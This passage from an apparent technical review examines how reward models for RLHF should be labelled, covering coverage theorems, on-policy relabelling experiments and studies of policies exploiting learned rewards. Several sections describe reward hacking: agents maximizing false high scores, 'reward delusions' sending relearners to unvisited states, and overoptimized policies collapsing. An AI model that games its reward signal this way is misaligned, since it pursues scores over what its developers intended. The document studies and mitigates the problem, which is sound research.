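Suppose the stronger policy in the example always outputs C. Every pair of its outputs then compares C with C, so no number of comparisons will reveal that C is bad. If the policy also produced something even worse, people would prefer C, and the reward model could learn that preference perfectly while still ranking both above A. An absolute rating of C, or one comparison of C with A, would reveal the problem. The failure is rarely this complete, because real policies keep some variety in their responses and reward models generalize between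 them. Still, "label what the policy does" is incomplete advice when the labels are comparisons. If both responses in a pair come independently from Ross and Bagnell's mix, half the pairs will compare the current policy's behaviour with the exploration data.

The guarantee is also limited to the best policy in the labelled sequence, or one picked from it at random, which matters a great deal for stronger policies. Ross and Bagnell can extend it to the last policy only if the policies' behaviour stabilises over the rounds, which they don't guarantee. In practice, the last policy often did as well.

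The sequence doesn't include a policy that someone trains later on the finished reward model. For that policy, the batch bound applies again, with all the accumulated data as ν, and the bound depends on the policy's own mismatch coefficient. If half the policy's responses are of a kind that made up one in 100,000 of the labelled ones, the coefficient is at least 50,000. The theorem supports continuing to label while training continues, but it gives no guarantee for policies trained after labelling stops.

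### When labels on one response inform another

Labels on the policy's outputs can tell us about the comparator's outputs if the reward depends on features that the responses share. The argument so far has assumed they can't, which is too pessimistic in this case. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1, where the second response's features lie exactly midway between those of the other two. If the reward is linear in the features, comparing the first two responses also determines the third's reward relative to theirs, because it must be 4.5 below the second, just as the second is 4.5 below the first.

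They also simulated both possibilities. With 100 responses described by 16 shared features, training on labels for 50 of them raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. With 500 unrelated responses, half of them labelled, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the average probability of the unlabelled half, although the data contained no evidence that any of those responses were good.

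*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory built on shared features to analyse a version of DPO that collects fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs in every round. Each round brings the policy closer to the target, and data from a closer policy cover the target better, which makes the next round more informative. On-policy labels therefore also reduce missed opportunity, but only indirectly.

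Training in on-policy rounds can require far fewer comparisons. In the worst case, a method limited to the starting policy's outputs needs about C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, where C measures how badly the data cover the target. With on-policy rounds, the total is about the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε), where R bounds the distance between the starting policy and the target. If C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, the limited method needs 100 million comparisons and the on-policy rounds need 250,000, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

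Both methods still need a first batch of about C comparisons before they learn anything useful. If the starting policy almost never gives the best response, learning doesn't start. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) states, in a proposition on the "necessity of deliberate exploration", that labelling only the current policy's samples can miss the best response until the number of rounds is exponentially large.

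Kim and colleagues' remedy closely resembles Ross and Bagnell's. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses, chosen so that no response's score stays much more uncertain than the rest. The choice depends only on the features, so researchers can make it before collecting labels. The method then needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the target.

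These results assume that the target policy has exactly the specified form, with a fixed and known list of features. A language model's features are learned, and the errors that worry people most occur when a new response resembles a good one in every feature the reward model uses but differs in one it ignores. The theory shows how on-policy labels can help on responses beyond the policy's own outputs, but not how often they help real reward models.

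### Coverage when the reward stays fixed

Song and colleagues study how far a policy can safely move without new labels. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting policy. If that ratio is at most C, and the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses is ε, regret is at most a constant times C · √ε.

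The guarantee for DPO requires a limit on the ratio for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. Without it, DPO can fit the preferences well on the labelled responses and still give some probability to a response that the starting policy never gives, because nothing in the training data discourages that response. For RLHF with a KL penalty, it is enough to have partial coverage, which limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. If learned scores lie between −R′ and R′, that divergence is at most 2R′/τ, where τ is the weight on the KL penalty. For example, scores between −1 and 1 with τ = 0.1 give a limit of 20.

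The theorem supports staying close to the labelled data. It doesn't support on-policy labelling, because the "online" method with the weaker requirement is ordinary RLHF, which samples online but keeps its reward model fixed. The proof also assumes that the learned scores are bounded, which Song and colleagues justify by noting that researchers commonly clip or normalize them.

A KL limit only loosely keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response can grow exponentially within the limit. For example, a KL divergence of 5 allows the trained policy to give, half the time, a response that the starting policy gives about once in 88,000 times. If the reward model overrates that response by two points, the mistake adds less than 0.0001 to its mean squared error on the starting policy's responses,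 but it makes the reward model overestimate the trained policy's responses by one point on average.

### Do the best responses matter most?

Perhaps labels should go to excellent responses, wherever they come from. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-reward responses, and that ranking those responses correctly is enough to guide training well.

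Their theorem puts true rewards on a percentile scale, so that the starting policy's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1. It assumes that the learned score is a function of the true reward and has the same even spread. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence of the optimal policy doesn't depend on which errors the reward model makes, and the policy's average true reward is

∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/τ) du / [τ · (e^(1/τ) − 1)]

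where g(u) is the true reward of the responses that score u. The exponential weight makes the top scores count most. At τ = 0.1, the top tenth of scores accounts for 63 percent of the policy's output, and the bottom half accounts for less than 1 percent.

The weight depends on u, however, which is the learned score. A response gets a heavy weight because the reward model likes it, whether or not it is any good. Zhang and colleagues' "top wrong" case reverses the order among the best responses only, so everything with a top score is still fairly good. The formula can also handle a reward model that swaps the best 1 percent of responses with the worst 1 percent. The average true reward then comes out as follows:

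| | No errors | Order reversed within the best 10% | Best 1% and worst 1% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 (KL about 1.3) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| τ = 0.01 (KL about 3.6) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Scrambling the ranking of the top tenth of responses can never lower quality by more than about a tenth. Letting a few terrible responses into the top scores does far more damage, and the damage grows steeply as optimization gets stronger. The claim that correct ranking at the top is sufficient holds only under the even-spread assumption, because if the best responses fill the top scores, there is no room for a bad one. Real reward models don't limit how many responses can get top scores. They also give different scores to equally good responses, for example by scoring longer ones higher, which the theorem rules out.

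The percentile scale also doesn't show how much damage a response does. A seriously damaging response is at the bottom, no further from the middle than the best response is. So the theorem's claim that errors at the high end dominate holds as long as "high" refers to the learned score, and the overoptimization term already covers those errors.

Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with rubrics as the reward. A rubric is a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for a prompt, which a language model checks against each response. They refined their initial rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished pairs of responses from other models, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting scores. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, and its judgments stood in for the true reward. The accuracy columns show how often the rubrics agreed with that judge, counting ties as errors. The win rates are against the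 stronger Qwen3-8B on health questions.

| Rubrics refined with | Accuracy on Qwen3-8B's responses | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One pair from a good model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One pair from a better model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs from the better model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
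| Four pairs from varied strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The two single-pair rows are the most informative. Rubrics from the better model's pair were less accurate on the starting policy's own responses but more accurate on a stronger model's, and training with them went better. This counts against judging a reward model only on the policy's current responses. The last two rows fit the tail theory less well, since accuracy on the stronger responses fell slightly while the win rate rose. In longer runs, overoptimization also began later with the rubrics refined using varied strong responses.

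The benefit of adding other models' responses may depend on the rubric format. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such responses to an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model's training data, alongside 5,000 from the policy, the reward model did not guide the policy any better. They note that other teams have succeeded with far larger datasets, up to 20 million examples. In each of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the reward stayed fixed while one policy trained on it, so the results bear on overoptimization by that policy but do not show what errors a later, stronger policy would find.

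### Errors that limited training never reaches

The inequality assumes that the policy fully maximizes the learned reward. Real training starts from a particular policy, changes it gradually and then stops, which alters the effect of some errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses these effects for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, using a simplified policy and exact gradients.

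They prove that errors on improbable responses hardly matter at first. Training on the learned reward and training on the true reward lead to nearly the same policy, within a distance ε up to time T, if the starting probability of all the wrongly scored responses together is at most

2ε / [Δ · exp(10B²T)]

where Δ is the largest error and B is the size of the largest feature vector. This supports concentrating labels on what the policy is likely to do. But the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With B = 1, going from T = 1 to T = 2 divides it by about 22,000. Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that harm will follow, but the reassurance runs out quickly for a policy that becomes stronger through longer training.

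Some errors even help. In one of their simulations, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the others −1, and the starting policy gives the mediocre response more often than the best. Training on the true reward moves the policy to the mediocre response, where it stays for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. The middle bracket of the regret formula accounts for this, since it is positive when a policy stops short of the maximum and has a lower learned reward than the comparator.

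Shang and colleagues used the theory to design better accuracy measures for reward models. The usual measure counts every wrongly ranked pair. One of their measures ignores a mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to move the policy towards that response. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted the gain in a simulated true reward. Ignoring these mistakes usually improved the prediction, although the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

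They also tried weighting each example by how probable its responses were under the starting policy, which is close to the assumption behind decision-focused reward training. This did not help consistently. They tested finished reward models, so the result doesn't settle where to collect new labels, and the starting policy's probabilities may poorly predict where the policy ends up.

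## Evidence that accuracy near the current policy helps

The case for labelling mainly what the current policy does rests on three claims:

- A reward error harms a policy only if the policy produces the responses that the reward model scores wrongly.
- Labels on those responses correct the error.
- The policy changes slowly enough for the labels to stay relevant while it trains on them.

If all three are true, a reward model can be wrong about most possible responses and still train the policy well.

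The claim about harm follows from how reinforcement learning updates a policy. Methods such as PPO sample responses from the current policy, score them, and make the ones with above-average scores more likely. In a simplified version of the notation that Ackermann and colleagues use, each update follows the gradient

E[A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

where the average E is over prompts and the current policy's own responses, and A is the amount by which a response's score exceeds the policy's average for that prompt. A response that the policy never samples doesn't enter this average, however badly the reward model scores it. But each update also changes the policy, so an error that was harmless at one stage of training may matter at a later one.

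Hu and colleagues give a matching bound for policies that act over many steps. Suppose the reward model's error averages at most ε per step over the current policy's behaviour, and the training algorithm's estimates of long-run reward are within α of what the learned reward implies. Those estimates are then within ε/(1 − γ) + α of the true long-run reward, again on average over that behaviour. The discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, was 0.99 in their experiments, so an average error of 0.01 per step could add up to 1. They offer the bound as an intuition, and it covers only what the policy already does. Improving the policy requires comparing its usual actions with ones it seldom takes, and the bound doesn't limit errors on the rare ones.

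Experiments can test whether labels correct the errors and for how long, but nearly all of them score the policy that trained alongside the reward model. They can show whether labels near a policy reduce overoptimization for that policy, but not what errors a stronger policy would find if it trained on the same reward model.

### Labels gathered only at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. They normally gathered comparisons throughout training. When they gathered them all at the beginning instead, the results were poor and sometimes strange. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. Their explanation was that a reward model fitted only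 to early behaviour captures part of the true reward, and the agent then maximizes that part.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected comparisons of responses from their latest language model policies, and updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. According to Wolf and colleagues, they did this to correct the reward model's poor calibration among high-scoring responses, where it had few labels. Bai and colleagues also trained policies on two equal-sized sets of comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose set included comparisons of newer policies' responses, which suggests that the choice of responses to label matters as well as the number of labels.

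### The same number of labels on different behaviour

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of where to use a fixed number of labels. They began with a small navigation problem in which an agent starts near one corner of a square and has to reach the opposite corner quickly, moving up to one unit in each direction per step. The agent gets only eight comparisons between pairs of five-step clips. The researchers tested three ways of choosing the clips: at random from all the agent's past behaviour, by how much several reward models disagreed about them, and from the agent's most recent behaviour. The random and disagreement methods mostly chose clips of places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster with comparisons of recent behaviour.

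The learned reward in that experiment matched the true reward poorly. The true reward was the negative distance to the goal at each step, and the learned one penalized detours more sharply, which made it more useful to an agent that was still wandering.

They then tested their method, QPA, on nine simulated control tasks, six in movement and three in handling objects. The table compares it with two earlier methods. PEBBLE selects clips for labelling where reward models disagree, and SURF does the same but also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions about unlabelled clips. Movement scores have a maximum of about 1,000, and handling scores are success rates.

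| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
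| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three methods on every task, but each task had only five runs, and the results varied widely. On the door-unlocking task, the standard deviation was about 38 percentage points for each method, so QPA's six-point lead there means little by itself. Its lead on the walking task is much more convincing.

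QPA differs from PEBBLE in two ways besides which clips people compare. It cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs, and it gives recent behaviour extra weight when estimating long-run reward. To separate these effects, Hu and colleagues changed only PEBBLE's choice of clips on three of the movement tasks, and performance rose considerably. Labels on current behaviour therefore seem to help, although the full gains in the table come from all three changes together.

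Another experiment asked 20 or 50 percent of its questions about clips from the agent's entire history, to look for high-reward behaviour that recent clips lacked. Performance fell on the movement tasks tested. Ross and Bagnell advise taking half the data from elsewhere, but they wanted exploration data that resemble good behaviour, such as an expert's flights. An agent's own history, by contrast, consists largely of clumsier behaviour it has already abandoned, and as Hu and colleagues point out, it contains high-reward clips only by chance.

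The recent behaviour also included some exploration, because the training algorithm, soft actor-critic, gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Removing that bonus made QPA perform worse. So the experiment shows that old behaviour is a poor use of scarce labels if the goal is to improve the current policy. It gives little evidence about the value of labelling unfamiliar behaviour that might be better than the policy's own, or bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly and a later policy might discover.

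The clips can also be too recent. QPA usually drew them from the last ten episodes. Drawing them from the last 50 removed the benefit on the running quadruped, but narrowing the pool to the last five didn't always help. Hu and colleagues suggest that two clips from a very small pool tend to look alike, so comparing them provides little information.

On some tasks, the policies stopped improving once the labels ran out. When labelling continued throughout training, QPA often learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, and on the running quadruped it ended with a higher score. Hu and colleagues think the learned reward may carry information about longer-term consequences that the true reward, given step by step, does not. This explanation fits Shang and colleagues' finding that some reward errors speed up training. If it is right, part of the benefit came from a reward that suited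 the policy's current stage of learning, and that gives no reason to expect the same reward to suit a more capable policy.

A script that knew the true reward gave nearly all of the preference labels in these experiments, so those labels had no mistakes. In a small trial with 100 comparisons by people on the cheetah running task, QPA again beat PEBBLE.

### Four rounds of relabelling

Wolf and colleagues studied the same idea in language models, using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. In each round, their 410-million-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds and repeated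 most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

The best results came from keeping the labels from every round and starting each round from the original policy. With this setup, the gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and policies reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence from the original policy. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four.

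More labels could explain this, since the fourth reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first from only 1,000. But Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on the latest round's comparisons alone, so that each had the same number of labels as the first reward model, but on responses from a later policy. The resulting policies still did far better than those from the first round. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policies collapsed to negative gold scores, while the policies from every version of relabelling stayed positive. This is good evidence that labels on a policy's recent outputs reduce overoptimization, although producing the later policy required the labels from earlier rounds.

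Keeping all the labels worked better than keeping only the latest, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Wolf and colleagues attributed this to the larger dataset. They also tried a sample from all the rounds that was no larger than one round's labels, and it did slightly better than the latest labels alone, so replacing some of the newest labels with older ones did no harm.

Labels on older behaviour hurt in the robot experiments but not here. One likely reason is that the policy here goes back to its original starting point. As it trains again, it passes through the kinds of responses that earlier policies gave, so the old labels cover behaviour it will produce at some stage. Hu and colleagues' agents continued training without restarting, so they had less need for labels on their past behaviour.

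Combining the reward models themselves was less effective. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or parameters of the models from all rounds did about as well as using only the newest model. By the fourth round, with 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score for each response came close to keeping all the labels.

### How far one round of labels reaches

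Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. When they kept all the labels, the two distributions grew closer as the policy's responses became more like those in the labelled data, then moved apart as the policy went further. This happened in every round, most rapidly in the first.

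That pattern is what the argument for decision-focused training predicts within the labelled region, but it also shows the reward model becoming less reliable outside it. However, the measure compares only overall distributions, so two reward models could rank the same responses very differently and still look alike. In the fourth round, reward models trained only on the latest labels consistently matched the gold distribution closely, yet their policies earned lower gold scores than the policies of reward models trained on all the labels.

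Repeated relabelling may never produce a reward model that needs no further correction after a policy optimizes against it. Researchers who study predictions that change what they predict call such a model "performatively stable", because refitting it to the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged. A theorem guarantees steady progress towards a stable model, but it requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the scores can make a very different policy optimal.

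Whether labels stay relevant as the policy changes therefore depends on how hard the policy trains between rounds and whether labelling can keep pace.

### Correcting the reward model may not rescue the policy

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy in every round worked better than continuing from the latest policy, even though restarting discards the optimization already done. Among the policies that continued, those that had overoptimized in the first two rounds didn't recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted each time, with reward-model data sampled across the rounds in the same way, improved with every round.

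Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long optimization, a policy gives nearly the same response every time. A better reward model can give that response a low score, but training can only shift the policy toward alternatives it still samples.

One compromise is to start each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. In experiments, average performance improved steadily with this method, and it worked better with the larger reward models, but the runs with the worst overoptimization did not recover.

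So labels on a policy's outputs can correct the reward model without undoing the damage to the policy. Recovery depends on having a policy that still produces better responses, which in these experiments meant restarting from the original policy. Restarting worked when each round added new labels, but training a new policy on a finished reward model is a harder test.

### Reusing old labels for a new policy

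Ackermann and colleagues first tested their reweighting of old labels on a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model was a tiny network that could match only part of the surface at a time. Ordinary training improved the policy at first, then made it worse. With reweighting, the reward model became more accurate around the current policy after each refit, and within three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

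In the language-model experiments, the policy summarized Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of summaries by the starting policy and later judged the results. The researchers refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, standard PPO beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time, and the new method beat them 73.6 percent of the time, averaged over three seeds. The new method also did better in single runs with larger policies, raising the win rate from 64.9 to 79.8 percent at 6.9 billion parameters. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, for example from 66.1 to 69.5 percent.

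These are large improvements, but it is doubtful how much of them comes from reweighting. The exact weight for a pair is p/p₀, where p and p₀ are the probabilities of both its responses under the current and the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues used a much flatter version in all their language-model experiments:

w = [p / (0.9 · p₀ + 0.1 · p)]^0.001

The fraction can never exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that should have counted 2,500 times, as in the earlier example, counts about 1.002 times, and a pair whose probability has fallen by a factor of 10⁴³ still counts about 0.91 times. The refitted reward model has therefore learned from almost the same weighted data as the original.

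The method also changes the KL penalty. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues measure the distance from the current policy instead of the starting one, on the grounds that the new reward model is accurate there. They tested the parts separately in single runs with the 1-billion-parameter policy:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, restarting the value estimates and optimizer | 60.0% |
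| PPO, moving the KL reference but keeping the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference, with no change to the reward model, accounts for about two thirds of the gain (7.9 of 12.1 points). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the policy move further than the original penalty allowed. Weakening the penalty alone also helped, but less than the full method.

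That leaves 4.2 points for refitting the reward model, but this compares single runs, and the three seeds of standard PPO in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Stronger weights didn't clearly help either. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0 and 74.4 percent, with no steady trend, against 64.4 percent for PPO. Perhaps a refitted network makes slightly different mistakes, so the policy can no longer benefit from exploiting the old network's mistakes. A refit with every weight equal to one would show whether the reweighting matters.

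Policies ended up better when they trained longer between refits, whereas more frequent refits should have helped if stale reward models were the main problem. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the estimates of long-run reward, which training also needs, are poor just after each refit. The toy problem is still a fair demonstration that reweighting can work when old labels cover the relevant region, but the language-model results are much weaker evidence for this.

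### Updating without new human labels

Several recent methods update the reward model during training but ask people for nothing new. They differ in where the new information comes from.

Human feedback can sometimes be used to grade outputs produced after it was written. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two answers and explain its choice. The training data include people's written criticisms of the same answers. Another language model checks whether each new explanation makes the same main points as the human criticism, and the result becomes a label for a second reward model, which the researchers keep updating as the explanations change. The criticisms can be reused for new explanations because the answers being compared stay the same. The researchers report that this does about as well as having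 human criticisms for all the data.

Tasks with checkable answers are another source. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, describes using them in its 2025 technical report on the Kimi K2 model. On open-ended tasks, the model acts as its own critic and judges answers against written criteria. During training, the laboratory keeps updating the critic on the current policy's attempts at tasks that a program can check, so that the critic's standards change along with the policy. A major developer has therefore adopted the idea, but correct answers to checkable problems are only indirect evidence about qualities such as whether a piece of advice is tactful.

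Other methods train the reward model on its own scores, which can reinforce its errors. In the three-response example, the focused model ranks the damaging response C first. If a policy starts to produce C and training uses the reward model's own ranking as a label, C's score will rise further.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports gains from a method of this kind, called R2M. After each policy update, the reward model treats the responses it scored highest and lowest for a prompt as a labelled pair. It also receives the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing the text. The researchers had found that these states tend to be more alike for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels. To limit computation, they update only the parts of the reward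 model that read the hidden states and produce the final score.

The table gives win rates with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to a set of chatbot questions, are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Summarization, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
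| Updated on its own scores | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Updated on its own scores, with hidden states (R2M) | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The middle row shows that updating on the reward model's own scores can make results worse. It helped slightly with the chatbot questions but lowered the summarization result by more than eight points. Adding the hidden states more than reversed that drop. After training, R2M's accuracy on held-out preferences was 77.4 or 78.6 percent, depending on the policy, compared with 72.3 percent for the frozen model.

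R2M depends on the hidden states of the policy it trains with. Before the updates, it was less accurate than the frozen model because it hadn't yet learned to use those states. A stronger policy would have different hidden states, so the finished reward model couldn't simply be used to score its outputs.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use only the text of the responses and are more careful about which of the reward model's own scores to trust. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses well above this prediction as good examples and those well below it as bad ones. It leaves out the rest, though this filtering becomes less strict as training goes on. The update then pushes the two groups further apart.

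Across six reward-model benchmarks, SAVE raised average accuracy from 76.0 to 77.3 percent with one policy and to 76.7 percent with another. Further training on a fixed set of preferences reached 76.4 percent. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, much as R2M does but without hidden states, left accuracy at about 76 percent. Wang and colleagues argue that such pairs force the reward model to separate responses even when they are equally good, so it learns superficial differences. Using the simple average of each group's scores in place of the prediction lowered accuracy to about 69 percent.

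SAVE was also run with a frozen policy, so the reward model still learned from the policy's responses, but those responses no longer changed with training. Average accuracy was 0.8 points lower with one policy and 0.3 points lower with the other. Following the policy as it changes therefore seems to help, but only slightly.

The benchmarks include many responses that the policy didn't write, so updating the reward model on one policy's outputs did not make it worse on other responses, at least on average. However, the reward model had already learned from a broad collection of preferences, and SAVE adjusted it only modestly. Judging other responses would be harder for a reward model trained only on one policy's outputs.

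SAVE also reports a rare test of a policy that did not train alongside the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a fresh policy on the finished reward model. With Qwen3-4B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7 percent with the original reward model, 53.3 percent for the policy trained alongside SAVE's reward model, and 54.2 percent for the fresh policy. The fresh policy beat the one trained alongside in five of six comparisons across two policy models and three measures. Updating the reward model on one policy's outputs had not left errors that ruined the next policy. But the fresh policy was the same model with the same kind of training, so it had no obvious way to find high-scoring behaviour that the earlier one had missed.

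## What a new policy finds where the reward was never checked

The case against decision-focused reward training concerns policies that behave differently from the one whose outputs people labelled. It runs as follows:

Premise 1: Labels gathered near one policy leave the reward of other behaviour open.

Premise 2: A neural network fitted to those labels gives some of the other behaviour falsely high scores.

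Premise 3: A policy with a different starting point or a better optimizer reaches some of that behaviour.

Conclusion: A reward model can train one policy well and still mislead the next.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because the reward model can give any score to a response that nobody has compared with another. The other two premises are claims about what networks and optimizers do in practice, and either can be false while the other is true.

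### A false score out of reach

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined reward networks trained only on an expert's behaviour. In their simplest task, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The researchers trained the network on the true reward for every step of the expert's play, so the labels contained no human error, and the network fitted those rewards closely.

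They then traced which pixels affected the score. The network had learned to give 1 if no goal square was visible after the move and 0 if one was. This rule agrees with the true one in the expert's play, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. To check, the researchers made images by hand. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a score close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added many goals, the score was negative, although the correct score was 1.

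So this network gave falsely high scores. Yet new policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a version of the task with two goals, because the agent could make a goal vanish only by reaching it. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the task included an object that removed every goal when touched, the learned reward would send the agent straight to that object. The agent could then exploit an error the network already had.

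The same method did worse on two Atari games. Policies trained on the learned reward scored about 40 percent as much as policies trained on the true one, with 142 points against 360 in Breakout and 712 against 1,746 in Seaquest. The Seaquest reward network responded mostly to the on-screen score counter. We can't tell from these totals whether the policies exploited errors in the learned reward or learned slowly from a poor signal. The study also didn't include a reward model trained on broader labels for comparison, so it is evidence only about what labels from one policy leave out.

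### Samplers and relearners

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) named the two policies that such tests compare the sampler and the relearner. The sampler trains while the reward model is still learning, and its behaviour supplies the clips for labelling. The relearner is a new policy that trains on the finished, frozen reward model. Most earlier work had evaluated only the sampler.

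McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward works only for its sampler, the method has really learned a policy, with the reward as a temporary aid. That is fine for someone who keeps the sampler and discards the reward, but such a reward is no use for training a later policy with a better algorithm.

In one of their experiments, a wall with a two-square gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The sampler usually stays inside, so few of the 2,500 labelled comparisons show much of the outside. The grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate the relearner, a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward, without trial and error.

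With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. In the bad cases, the network scored some unvisited squares higher than any visited square, and the relearner went to them. McKinney and colleagues call these false scores "reward delusions".

The researchers then averaged five networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helps because separate networks seldom overrate the same square. If one network gives an outside square 20 and the other four give it 0, the average is 4, less than the 10 available inside. The more important result is that averaging, a common remedy for overoptimization, hardly changed the sampler's performance. Anyone who tested only the sampler would have rated the two reward models about equally,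 although the unaveraged one was far more dangerous to train on.

This small experiment supports all three premises, but it doesn't compare focused labels with broad ones. The relearner also had perfect knowledge of the grid, which no real training run has.

### Eight times the practice, a worse reward

The main experiment by McKinney and colleagues comes closer to a comparison of labelling strategies. It uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of short clips, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, giving it about 20,000 or 160,000 steps per round (1 million or 8 million in total).

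For each amount of practice, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each, for a total of 50 relearning runs. More practice produced better samplers but also relearners that scored worse on the true reward.

The number of labels was the same throughout, so the difference had to come from which clips were labeled. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, the clips clustered at high true rewards, because the sampler soon learned to run well and kept doing so. The clips from a 1-million-step run covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model in the first case overfits to good running. It was trained on few clips of the transition from bad to good, so it gives poor guidance to a robot that can't yet run.

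Hu and colleagues' rule of labelling only the most recent clips would presumably concentrate the labels even more. In their experiments, the rule helped the policy trained alongside the reward model, just as extra practice helped the sampler here. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different policies.

This is weaker evidence than 50 independent runs would give, because five relearners that share a reward model also share its faults. Each setting therefore has only ten independent cases. The explanation comes from inspecting the clips. Holding the sampler fixed and changing only the mix of clips would test it better.

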